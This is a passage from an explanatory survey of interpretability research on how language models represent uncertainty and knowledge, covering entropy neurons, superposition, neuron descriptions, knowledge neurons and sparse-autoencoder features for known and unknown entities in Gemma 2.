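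When 12 selected entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 were fixed at their average values, 2.5% of the completions that had matched neither the model's memory nor the context changed to match the context, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. In three other models, fixing entropy neurons changed 2% to 6.2% of such completions. In Phi-1.5, however, only 0.4% of the completions from memory changed to match the context, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. Entropy neurons seem to restrain copying from the context a little, but they rarely determine which source the model follows when memory and context conflict.

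The overall number of switches was greater than for about 99% of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, but only 91% in Mistral 7B and 92.5% in Pythia 1.4B, below the usual 95% threshold. Tighidet and colleagues also found that the neurons they selected in Llama 3 8B had smaller output weights than its other neurons, so large output weights do not reliably identify entropy neurons.

Decoding always took the most probable token, and shrinking all the logits by a common factor can't change which token that is, so the switches must have another cause. The neurons may slightly raise or lower particular logits, which would matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Some models also add constant terms after normalisation, and these do not shrink with the rest. In either case, the switches are weak evidence about the neurons' main effect, which is on confidence.

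### Detecting uncertainty or adjusting it

Stolfo and colleagues examined one entropy neuron in detail, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small. On ordinary web text, it made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented some very bad ones. For example, after the token "Mes", the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy". The neuron became active and reduced the penalty for the mistake, so it might seem to have detected the error.

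An experiment with repeated text suggests that high confidence, rather than uncertainty, can activate neuron 2378. The researchers gave the model 100-token passages, each twice in a row. On the second pass, the model could copy the first and became very confident, and the neuron became more active. When they stopped its activation from rising above its first-pass average, entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. Anyone who took high activation as a sign of uncertainty in this test would have mistaken a confident model for an uncertain one.

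The neuron depends on certain earlier attention heads, which are separate units within the attention part of a layer, to recognise the repetition. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled three of them in layers 5 and 6, the neuron's activation fell almost to its first-pass level.

A neuron can be useful in this way without any information about whether a particular prediction is wrong. Training penalises a model by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave the correct token. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 99% when it is right and 1% when it is wrong. If a neuron changes these to 95% and 5%, the penalty rises by about 0.04 when the model is right and falls by about 1.6 when it is wrong. The change lowers the average penalty if the model is wrong more than about 2.5% of the time.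 Training could therefore produce a neuron that lowers confidence in every passage of a certain kind, only because the model is too often wrong there.

Next-token entropy is also a poor measure of factual uncertainty. When asked what sport Michael Dorvane plays, a model might split its probability between starting with "He" and "Michael", then write "tennis" with high confidence. Researchers would have to measure an entropy neuron's activation just before the answer, on questions sorted by whether the model can recall the fact, to find out whether the neuron responds to the model's ignorance. If it were more active for unknown facts than for known ones, even when the model was equally confident in both, it would carry information about ignorance that the output alone does not reveal.

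## How far can one neuron be read on its own?

Stolfo and colleagues used neuron 2378's weights to work out how it affects GPT-2 small, but most neurons are harder to interpret. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, early studies looked for neurons that respond to a single concept. Later studies found that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people would see as unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

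*DUNE* (2026) presents a method for splitting neurons into narrower subunits. It gives examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a very small chat model. Neuron 331 responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A neuron like these could separate known names from unknown ones perfectly in an experiment, then activate in ordinary use for unrelated reasons.

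### Why sparse concepts share neurons

The leading explanation is superposition: with more concepts to store than neurons, a model gives each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in networks small enough to understand fully. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each giving the strength of one concept. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. The network must compress the list into a shorter one, $h$, and then rebuild it:

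$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ is the network's direction for concept $i$. Training minimises the squared error $(x_i - x'_i)^2$, weighted by each concept's importance $I_i$.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the network stored more concepts when they were rarer. When they were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in the shape of a pentagon.

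Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between two forces. For a network without the ReLU, the error is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\bigl(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more concepts, and the second grows as their directions overlap. If only one dimension is available for two equally important concepts, dropping one adds 1 to the total, while storing them as $+1$ and $-1$ adds 2 because each concept interferes with the other. A linear network therefore never gains by sharing. A network with a ReLU can gain, because when only the first concept is present, the ReLU turns the negative rebuilt value of the second into the correct value, zero.

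With the ReLU, sharing causes errors only when both concepts are present. Suppose each is present with probability $p$. Each rebuilt value is then off by the smaller of the two strengths, whose average square is $1/6$, so the expected error is $p^2/3$. A network that drops one concept can do no better than guess its average strength, which costs $p/3 - p^2/4$. Sharing is better when

$$\frac{p^2}{3} < \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}, \qquad\text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{4}{7}.$$

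For concepts that are present 1% of the time, sharing makes the error about 99 times smaller. Most concepts in language are rarer than that, since few tokens have anything to do with Michael Jordan or chemistry. Larger models also have much more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular.

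These networks rebuild invented lists of numbers, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real models. The compressed list $h$ also doesn't pass through its own nonlinear function, so its entries are not neurons in the usual sense. Elhage and colleagues report that both clean and polysemantic neurons can form in their toy models. Similar, more recent experiments in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used 1,000 concepts. The networks represented frequent concepts better than rare ones, and they represented most concepts either almost fully or hardly at all.

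### Three concepts in two neurons

To see how superposition affects reading a single neuron, suppose a model uses two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, to store three concepts: an unfamiliar name (A), a chemical formula (B) and a famous name (C).

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Projection onto A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unfamiliar name | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| B, chemical formula | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.28 |
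| C, famous name | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds as strongly to chemical formulas as to unfamiliar names. A researcher who tests it only on unfamiliar and famous names gets an AUROC of 1 and may conclude that it detects only unfamiliar names. Neuron 2's activation distinguishes A from B. The projection onto A combines the two activations as $0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2$, and a threshold of 0.5 on this sum picks out A alone.

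The projection still isn't perfect, because three directions in two dimensions can't all be at right angles to each other. If an unfamiliar name and a famous one are both active at full strength, the two neurons have activations of −0.2 and 0.6. The projection onto A is then only 0.2, which is too low for the threshold to detect the unfamiliar name.

Neuron 1 alone could still work well at the end of questions about athletes, where chemical formulas are almost never present.

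### The interpretability illusion

To find out which concepts share a neuron, a researcher might look at the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the answer can depend on which texts the researcher searches. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. Their "neurons" are the 768 entries of a vector that the final layer computes to represent the sentence, not neurons in an MLP block.

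Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences with the highest values for entry 221 were about the meaning of songs, including one by Johnny Cash. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium. In novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Each collection alone would have suggested a clear meaning for the entry.

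Pairs of annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets made of sentences that activated one entry most, compared with 14% of the sets drawn at random. But they also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets made of sentences that lay furthest along a random direction, which nobody would expect to have a meaning. The annotated entries averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

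Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region. The sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction represents nothing. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there, and some found far more patterns than others.

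The comparison with random directions counts less against MLP neurons than against the entries of a final-layer vector, because no nonlinear function favours those individual entries. But the warning about top examples applies to any unit. A neuron whose top examples are all unanswerable trivia questions may look like a neuron for ignorance, while its top examples from code, fiction or medical notes could suggest something else. A few units in BERT did behave consistently. For 1.9% of the pairs of an entry and a word, the word became steadily more or less common as the entry's value increased in all four collections, compared with 23% to 30% in any single collection.

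### What tests of written descriptions found

Reading examples by hand is slow, so OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL from the examples that activated it most. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and OpenAI scored the description by the correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the descriptions score poorly and that GPT-4 writes worse descriptions than people do.

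Even the highest-scoring descriptions were unreliable. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons activated on only 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted. One neuron that GPT-4 had described as responding to days of the week activated for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another. It also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

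A description can score high despite such errors because OpenAI tested it on five passages with top activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the random passages contains "2001", which is very unlikely. Among the 300 neurons, a higher score didn't mean a more accurate description.

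Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions suggested. The model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons encode the year, giving them the activations they had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". When they chose groups of neurons by GPT-4's descriptions, the groups worked no better than random ones on most tasks. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, but it took hundreds of them. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

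Descriptions have improved since then. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, generating 25 candidate descriptions at a time and keeping the best. They described positive and negative activations separately, which matters in a gated model. One neuron, for example, activated most negatively on text about the Pacific Northwest and most positively on phrases such as "east coast". On 100 random neurons, the machine's descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55.

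These scores depend heavily on the model that predicts the activations. With a general-purpose model instead of one trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The test passages were again mostly top examples, so we can learn little from the scores about a neuron's moderate activations. Choi and colleagues themselves mention "bible" neurons that also activate on text unrelated to the Bible.

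The newest methods allow a neuron to have more than one description. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of groups, one for each concept. It uses language models to propose broad descriptions, break them into parts, cluster the parts and refine each one against the neuron's activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a simpler method that sorts a sample of the top 1% of activations into five clusters and describes each cluster separately. Such methods are needed because a single good score is weak evidence that a neuron has a single meaning. In *DUNE*, the description of neuron 543, the one that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, scored 0.93.

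### Knowledge neurons

The best-known attempt to read knowledge from single neurons concerns the facts a model stores, not its awareness of them. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons in BERT that help it complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their data covered 27,738 facts, with about nine wordings for each relation. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron raised the probability of the right answer, and for each wording they kept the neurons whose score was at least a fifth of the highest. They then dropped neurons kept for only a few wordings, since these might respond to particular words or grammar.

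This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the last threshold until the average was between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared 0.09.

Dai and colleagues then changed these neurons and compared the results with those for other neurons:

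| Change | Result for knowledge neurons | Result for comparison neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Set activations to zero | Probability of right answer falls by 29.0% | Falls by 1.5% |
| Double activations | Probability of right answer rises by 31.2% | Falls by 1.3% |
| Rewrite output vectors to favour a new answer | New answer comes first in 34.4% of cases | 0% |

In the first two rows, the comparison neurons were those with the highest activations. In the last row, they were random. To replace "Dublin" with another city, the researchers changed each neuron's output vector $w_j$ to

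$$w_j - t + 8t',$$

where $t$ and $t'$ are BERT's vectors for the old and new words. The 34.4% success rate is weaker evidence of storage than it seems. Any neuron that is active at the blank will push the model towards the new word after this change, whatever it did before, and random neurons are probably inactive there. A fairer control would rewrite neurons that are just as active but have low attribution scores.

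Dai and colleagues also weakened BERT's recall of a whole relation by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons for places of birth to zero. BERT's perplexity on such facts roughly doubled, while its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1%. This suggests that some of the neurons are tied to a type of question more than to a particular fact.

### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to the difference between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those", and found just two neurons in BERT. The search picked out neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun that they tested, and neuron 2096 in layer 10 for most combinations with "this" or "that". This difference was about as localised as facts were, and the neurons for both were mainly in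 the top layers.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made "two", "several" and other plural words less likely, though the search had used none of them. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. They propose that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge.

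Niu and colleagues also found that editing neurons rarely changed the model's choice, flipping at most 5.2% of choices in the grammar tests they highlight. The 29% fall in probability that Dai and colleagues report may not change the model's answer either, since an answer that drops from 0.60 to 0.43 may still be the most likely one. In other tests that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons changed facts as intended in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the data.

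ROME, a stronger editing method that changes the weights of a whole MLP layer, almost always succeeded on the sentence it targeted. But after an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

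These failures are good evidence that the edits changed something narrower than a fact, but they don't show that the model stores no facts. A model can often recall a fact in one direction and not the other, which the definitions of Calderon and colleagues allow for, so it may store the two directions separately. Whether that counts as "knowledge" depends partly on the definition. The finding about grammar is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the search picks up neurons that promote a word, whatever the reason.

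### Single facts, relations and abilities

If knowledge neurons store a fact, rewording the prompt should identify the same neurons. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Capability Localization* (2025) using GPT-J, a larger model than BERT. They worded each of 1,000 facts in five ways, such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is" and "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The neurons for two wordings of the same fact overlapped by 37.3% according to the paper's main text, but 27.5% according to its introduction.

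Huang and colleagues also compared the knowledge neurons with random ones. Doubling the activations of the knowledge neurons raised the probability of the right answer in 85.1% of cases, compared with 72.3% for random neurons. Setting the knowledge neurons to zero lowered it in 72.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random neurons. The researchers conclude that existing methods cannot localise individual facts. But these figures count only the direction of each change, not its size, so knowledge neurons could still have larger effects, as they did in BERT.

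The same researchers had more success with abilities than with single facts. When they averaged each neuron's score over a set of problems, the selected neurons overlapped by 96.4% on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They argue that these neurons support an ability that the problems share. Averaging also evens out accidents of wording, which could explain some of the contrast with single facts. A fairer comparison would average the scores for one fact over hundreds of phrasings.

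Relations are broader than single facts but narrower than general abilities. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 12 relations in Llama 2, including which sport a person plays and who runs a company. For each relation, they selected the 3,000 units that best separated its prompts from those for the other relations. These units include the two products inside a gated neuron and the entries of the MLP block's output, so not all of them are neurons in the sense used here.

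Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy on most relations, including for people and companies that the search had not used, while setting 3,000 random units to zero made little difference. However, the model could still recall some of the facts in all but one case. The relations for a person's father and mother shared 2,053 units, which is unsurprising because their prompts named many of the same people. Occupation and sporting position shared 297, whereas two random sets of this size would share about 11. Switching off the units for one relation sometimes lowered accuracy on an apparently unrelated one and sometimes raised it. Liu and colleagues conclude that many neurons contribute to a fact and that none fully encodes it alone.

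A fact can involve many neurons without being spread evenly over the whole model. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou distinguish "value" neurons, which directly raise the probability of the answer, from "query" neurons in earlier layers, which help activate the value neurons. In GPT-2 large and Llama 7B, many neurons contributed to each prediction, but changing about 300 value neurons or 1,000 query neurons strongly affected it.

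A neuron for "which sport does this person play?" would probably respond as much to the question about Michael Dorvane as to the one about Michael Jordan, since both ask for a sport. Liu and colleagues selected their units using only prompts that the model answered correctly, so their results can't confirm this. If it is true, such neurons would indicate the kind of fact the prompt requires, but not whether the model can recall it.

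### Why neurons are still worth reading

Neurons have one advantage over arbitrary directions: the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. In a space without one, such as the residual stream, no single entry is special, because rotating all the vectors and undoing the rotation in the weights that read them would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

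The same trick fails for an MLP's hidden layer. If two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees first gives about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1. The outputs differ, so the computation depends on which axes the neurons occupy. This can encourage concepts to line up with neurons during training, although superposition works against that alignment.

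Some neurons are clean, meaning that they respond to a single feature. Elhage and colleagues give the example of curve detectors in image networks, but add that clean neurons seem rare in large language models. The plural neuron in BERT comes close, though it also responds to "scattered". A neuron is also a real part of the model, whereas a learned direction depends on the method and data used to find it. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that dictionary features are better units of analysis than knowledge neurons, but researchers have traced whole circuits using neurons alone.

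Choi and colleagues give two practical reasons for keeping neurons as the unit of analysis. First, descriptions of neurons can already help people find the causes of a model's mistakes, without the compute needed to train a dictionary. Second, a polysemantic neuron may even help with this. If a "bible" neuron activates on an unrelated question and contributes to a wrong answer, the collision between concepts is the cause people need to find.

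### Why ignorance is a hard case

Someone can check a description such as "days of the week" by testing the neuron on seven words, but there is no such list for ignorance. If a neuron responds whenever Llama 3.1 8B can't answer, its top examples might include an obscure footballer, an invented medicine and a minor battle. A person reading them would probably see "rare names" or no pattern at all, because the examples have only one thing in common, which is that the model can't answer questions about them.

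Automatic scoring has the same weakness. To predict such a neuron's activations from the correct description, the scoring model would need information about which questions Llama can't answer. The vaguer, incorrect description "rare names" might score higher. Labels from repeated sampling would be a better test than any written description, because they come from Llama's answers.

Attribution also has trouble when there is no right answer or the neuron is inactive. The search for knowledge neurons measures what raises the probability of the right answer, but a question about Michael Dorvane has none. A researcher could use the probability of "I don't know" instead, but would then find neurons that promote abstaining for any reason. Integrated gradients also multiply by a neuron's activation, so a neuron that is active for known names and inactive for unknown ones gets a score of zero on questions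 about unknown names. Setting its activation to zero changes nothing on those questions either. To test the neuron, researchers would have to raise its activation on unknown names or set it to zero on known ones.

There may also be no single neuron to find. Thousands of neurons might each respond to a few familiar names, and all of them would stay inactive for Dorvane. Later layers could respond to their combined output and cause the model to decline when that output is absent. Each neuron would then have an AUROC barely above 0.5 across all names, and removing one would have almost no effect.

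Superposition also makes inactivity ambiguous. In the example with two neurons, the projection onto A is zero when no concept is present, but also when A has a strength of 1 and C has a strength of 1.25, because $1 - 0.8 \times 1.25 = 0$. A low reading for "unfamiliar name" could mean that the name is familiar, that there is no name, or that another concept has cancelled the signal.

The toy models represent frequent and important concepts best, so a clear signal is still possible. Unfamiliar names appear throughout a language model's training text. If separating them from familiar names improves the model's predictions, training could give that difference a strong direction of its own, although the direction need not line up with any neuron.

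## How do dictionary methods isolate "known" and "unknown"?

If a model separates familiar from unfamiliar names along a direction that doesn't line up with any neuron, a search through neurons will find only parts of it. Dictionary methods search for the directions themselves, which are called features. In the best-known result, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified two such features in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One is active mostly on people, films, cities and songs that the model can recall facts about, and the other mostly on those it can't. It is less clear whether these features track knowledge or only fame, and how much the model relies on them in ordinary use.

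### How a sparse autoencoder works

Like the autoencoders behind Neuronpedia's GPT-2 features, those for Gemma 2 rewrite a residual-stream vector $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions. The encoder computes one number for every entry in the dictionary:

$$p = x\,W_{\mathrm{enc}} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}.$$

A threshold then sets most of these numbers to zero. Ferrando and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Gemma 2, in which each entry $j$ has its own learned threshold $\theta_j$:

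$$a_j = \begin{cases} p_j & \text{if } p_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The decoder rebuilds the vector from the entries that remain:

$$\hat x = \sum_j a_j\, d_j + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to minimise

$$\mathcal L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_0,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert_0$ is the number of active entries. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for every entry in use.

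The threshold removes weak readings like the one in the earlier example of three concepts in two neurons. There, an unfamiliar name at full strength gave a reading of 1 on its own direction but also 0.28 on the direction for chemical formulas. An autoencoder that had learned the three directions, with a threshold of 0.5 for each, would set the 0.28 to zero and rebuild the vector from "unfamiliar name" alone.

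The penalty can make the autoencoder miss weak signals. Suppose a direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others in use. Including it with activation $a_j$ removes $a_j^2$ from the error and adds $\lambda$ to the penalty, so it lowers the total loss only if $a_j > \sqrt\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 4, the loss is lower when the autoencoder leaves out any signal weaker than 2. A weak signal for "I can't answer this" could therefore exist in the residual stream and have no entry in the dictionary.

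A dictionary feature is one entry in the dictionary, with an activation $a_j$ and a direction $d_j$. A neuron also has an activation and an output vector, but it is part of the model, whereas a separate network computes the feature. Each neuron belongs to a single MLP block, but many neurons and attention heads can contribute along a feature's direction, from any layer up to the layer where the dictionary is applied.

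### Sorting players, films, cities and songs

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For each one, they collected attributes such as a player's birthplace, a film's director, a city's country or a song's album. They prompted Gemma 2 to complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by".

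The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded entities with only one right. They acknowledge that a model may guess an attribute correctly, or know facts about the entity that they didn't ask for. For example, a city's name often hints at its country, so a model can name the country without knowing anything else about the city. A film also counts as known if the model recalls its director and year, even if it can't name the screenwriter.

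They recorded the features at the last token of each name, such as "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", where the model can combine the parts of the name. They used half of the entities to choose features, 10% to choose settings and 40% for testing.

### The separation score

For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues computed the share of unknown entities on which it was active at all, $f_j^{\text{unknown}}$, and the same share for known entities. The separation score for the unknown is the difference:

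$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}.$$

A feature's "known" score is its "unknown" score with the sign reversed. A feature that is active on 92% of unknown players and 4% of known ones has an "unknown" score of $0.92 - 0.04 = 0.88$. This equals informedness with the threshold at zero, and for a feature that is either on or off, it corresponds to an AUROC of $(1+0.88)/2 = 0.94$. The score ignores how strongly a feature is active.

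A feature for unknown players might only respond to obscure surnames. To find one that works for all four types of entity, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest:

$$\arg\max_{l,\,j}\ \min_{t}\ s_{l,j}^{\text{unknown},\,t},$$

where $l$ is the layer and $t$ the type. With invented scores, the choice might look like this:

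| Feature | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Y | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

X has the better average but does badly on songs, so Y ranks higher. The researchers also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, because it would not be specific to names.

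A feature is unlikely to get a high score by chance, even though the search covers so many features. With 16,384 features per layer, a common size, the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B have about 688,000. If there were 1,000 known and 1,000 unknown entities of one type, the score of a feature unrelated to whether an entity is known would have a standard deviation of at most 0.022. The highest score among 688,000 such features would then be only about 0.1. The more serious risk is that a feature separates the two groups for the wrong reason.

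In the 2B model, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features with the best worst-case scores were in layer 13 for known entities and layer 15 for unknown ones. Scores were also highest in the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The unknown feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". These names are made of ordinary words, so odd spelling can't explain the response. But the feature was also active on "Michael Joordan", which most readers would recognize as a misspelling of Michael Jordan.

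### New songs and predictable words

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The known feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. The difference is in the expected direction, but the unknown feature was inactive on almost half of the titles in both Gemma models. This may be partly because song titles often repeat, so a new song can have a title the model has already seen. The test also can't separate knowledge from fame, because none of the songs was famous before its release.

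A feature could also respond to how predictable a name is. After "Michael", the token "Jordan" is easy to predict, while the end of an obscure name is not. On ordinary web text, Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's activation with the probability the model had given the current token. The correlation was 0.067 for the known feature in Gemma 2 2B and zero for the unknown feature, and they conclude that predictability can't explain either feature.

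That conclusion is safer for the unknown feature. If a feature is on for a share $f$ of tokens, its correlation with the probability $p$ is

$$r = \frac{\bar p_{\text{on}} - \bar p_{\text{off}}}{\sigma_p}\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}.$$

The known feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, so even a large difference in predictability between those tokens and the rest produces a small correlation. If the feature were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens that activate it are about 0.87 standard deviations more predictable than the rest (0.067 / √(0.006 × 0.994) ≈ 0.87).

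### Fame and spelling

The labels in this study correlate with the subject's fame, because models recall more about subjects that appear more often in their training text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The share of correct answers was 5% for the least viewed subjects and 52% for the most viewed. Another 14% of the answers about the most viewed subjects were errors based on something the model associates with the subject. A feature that tracks fame would not distinguish these errors from the correct answers.

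A model's activations can distinguish famous people from obscure ones even when the model can't answer questions about the famous ones. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured how spread out activations are in a family of Polish language models, without using a dictionary. The measure separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. Yet by the strictest standard, the largest model answered correctly for 19 of the 42 famous athletes and the smallest for none, so the measure can't have been tracking whether the smallest model could answer.

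The same study found a smaller effect of the names themselves. The measure separated obscure real athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, although both should look equally unfamiliar. Some of this may reflect partial familiarity with the real names, so the full separation is an upper limit on the effect of odd wording.

Invented names make this problem worse. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 real and 50 fake things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". One dictionary feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the fakes and none of the real ones. But the length of a name's vector before the first layer was enough to identify fakes with 83% accuracy, so much of the difference was already present in the tokens. However, one attention head separated obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC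 of 0.993, so odd names are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Ferrando and colleagues used real entities and tested what the model could recall about each, which reduced the risk of selecting a feature that tracks something other than knowledge. Later uses of their score have not always taken these precautions. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) treats names such as Harry Potter as known and synthetic names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as unknown. A feature chosen this way could equally reflect whether a name is famous, whether it is made up, or whether the model knows about the entity.

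### Steering the model towards a refusal

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction to the residual stream of the chat model:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_j.$$

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The strength $\alpha$ was between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted replies that contained a standard phrase for declining, such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

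With the unknown feature raised, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly every question for all four types of entity, even about a famous basketball player. Raising the known feature slightly reduced refusals, and the model then invented facts about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. As a control, the researchers ran the same test with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

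In their example, the model's answer about Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, changed with the steering strength. Without steering, it answered that he was born in Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300, it answered that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500, still within the chosen range, it called him "a professional soccer player". At 700, its output was a request for the correct spelling.

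The researchers also removed the direction from the model. They took every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream and subtracted the part of its output that lies along $d$, a direction of length 1:

$$W \leftarrow W - W d^{\top} d.$$

After this change, no attention head or neuron can write in that direction. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than steering that the direction matters in normal use, because nothing pushes the model to an extreme. But the change applies at every layer and token, so it also removes part of any other feature that overlaps with the direction. The ten random features were a control for steering, and the matching control here would be to remove random directions.

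The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, except that raising the known feature in Llama did not reduce refusals.

The autoencoders and the search used the base model, but the features also changed how the chat model replied. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used a distinction the base model already had. Researchers have reported a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar names suppress the default refusal.

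They also asked the chat model directly, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Raising the unknown feature on known names weakened that preference, and raising the known feature on unknown names strengthened it slightly. The features therefore somewhat affect what the model says about its own knowledge, but its answers are poor when the features are left unchanged.

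### Do the features matter at their natural values?

Adding a steering vector twice as long as the activation vector it changes puts the model in a state that no ordinary question produces. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) therefore repeated the tests on the same two features with values that occur naturally. It confirmed that the features separate known from unknown entities and that strong steering with the unknown feature makes the model abstain. But abstention hardly changed until the unknown feature exceeded its natural range.

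They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one into the other. If $B$ is the rate of abstention, the share of the natural difference that this carries over is

$$\rho = \frac{B_{\text{known, with the unknown entity's value}} - B_{\text{known}}}{B_{\text{unknown}} - B_{\text{known}}}.$$

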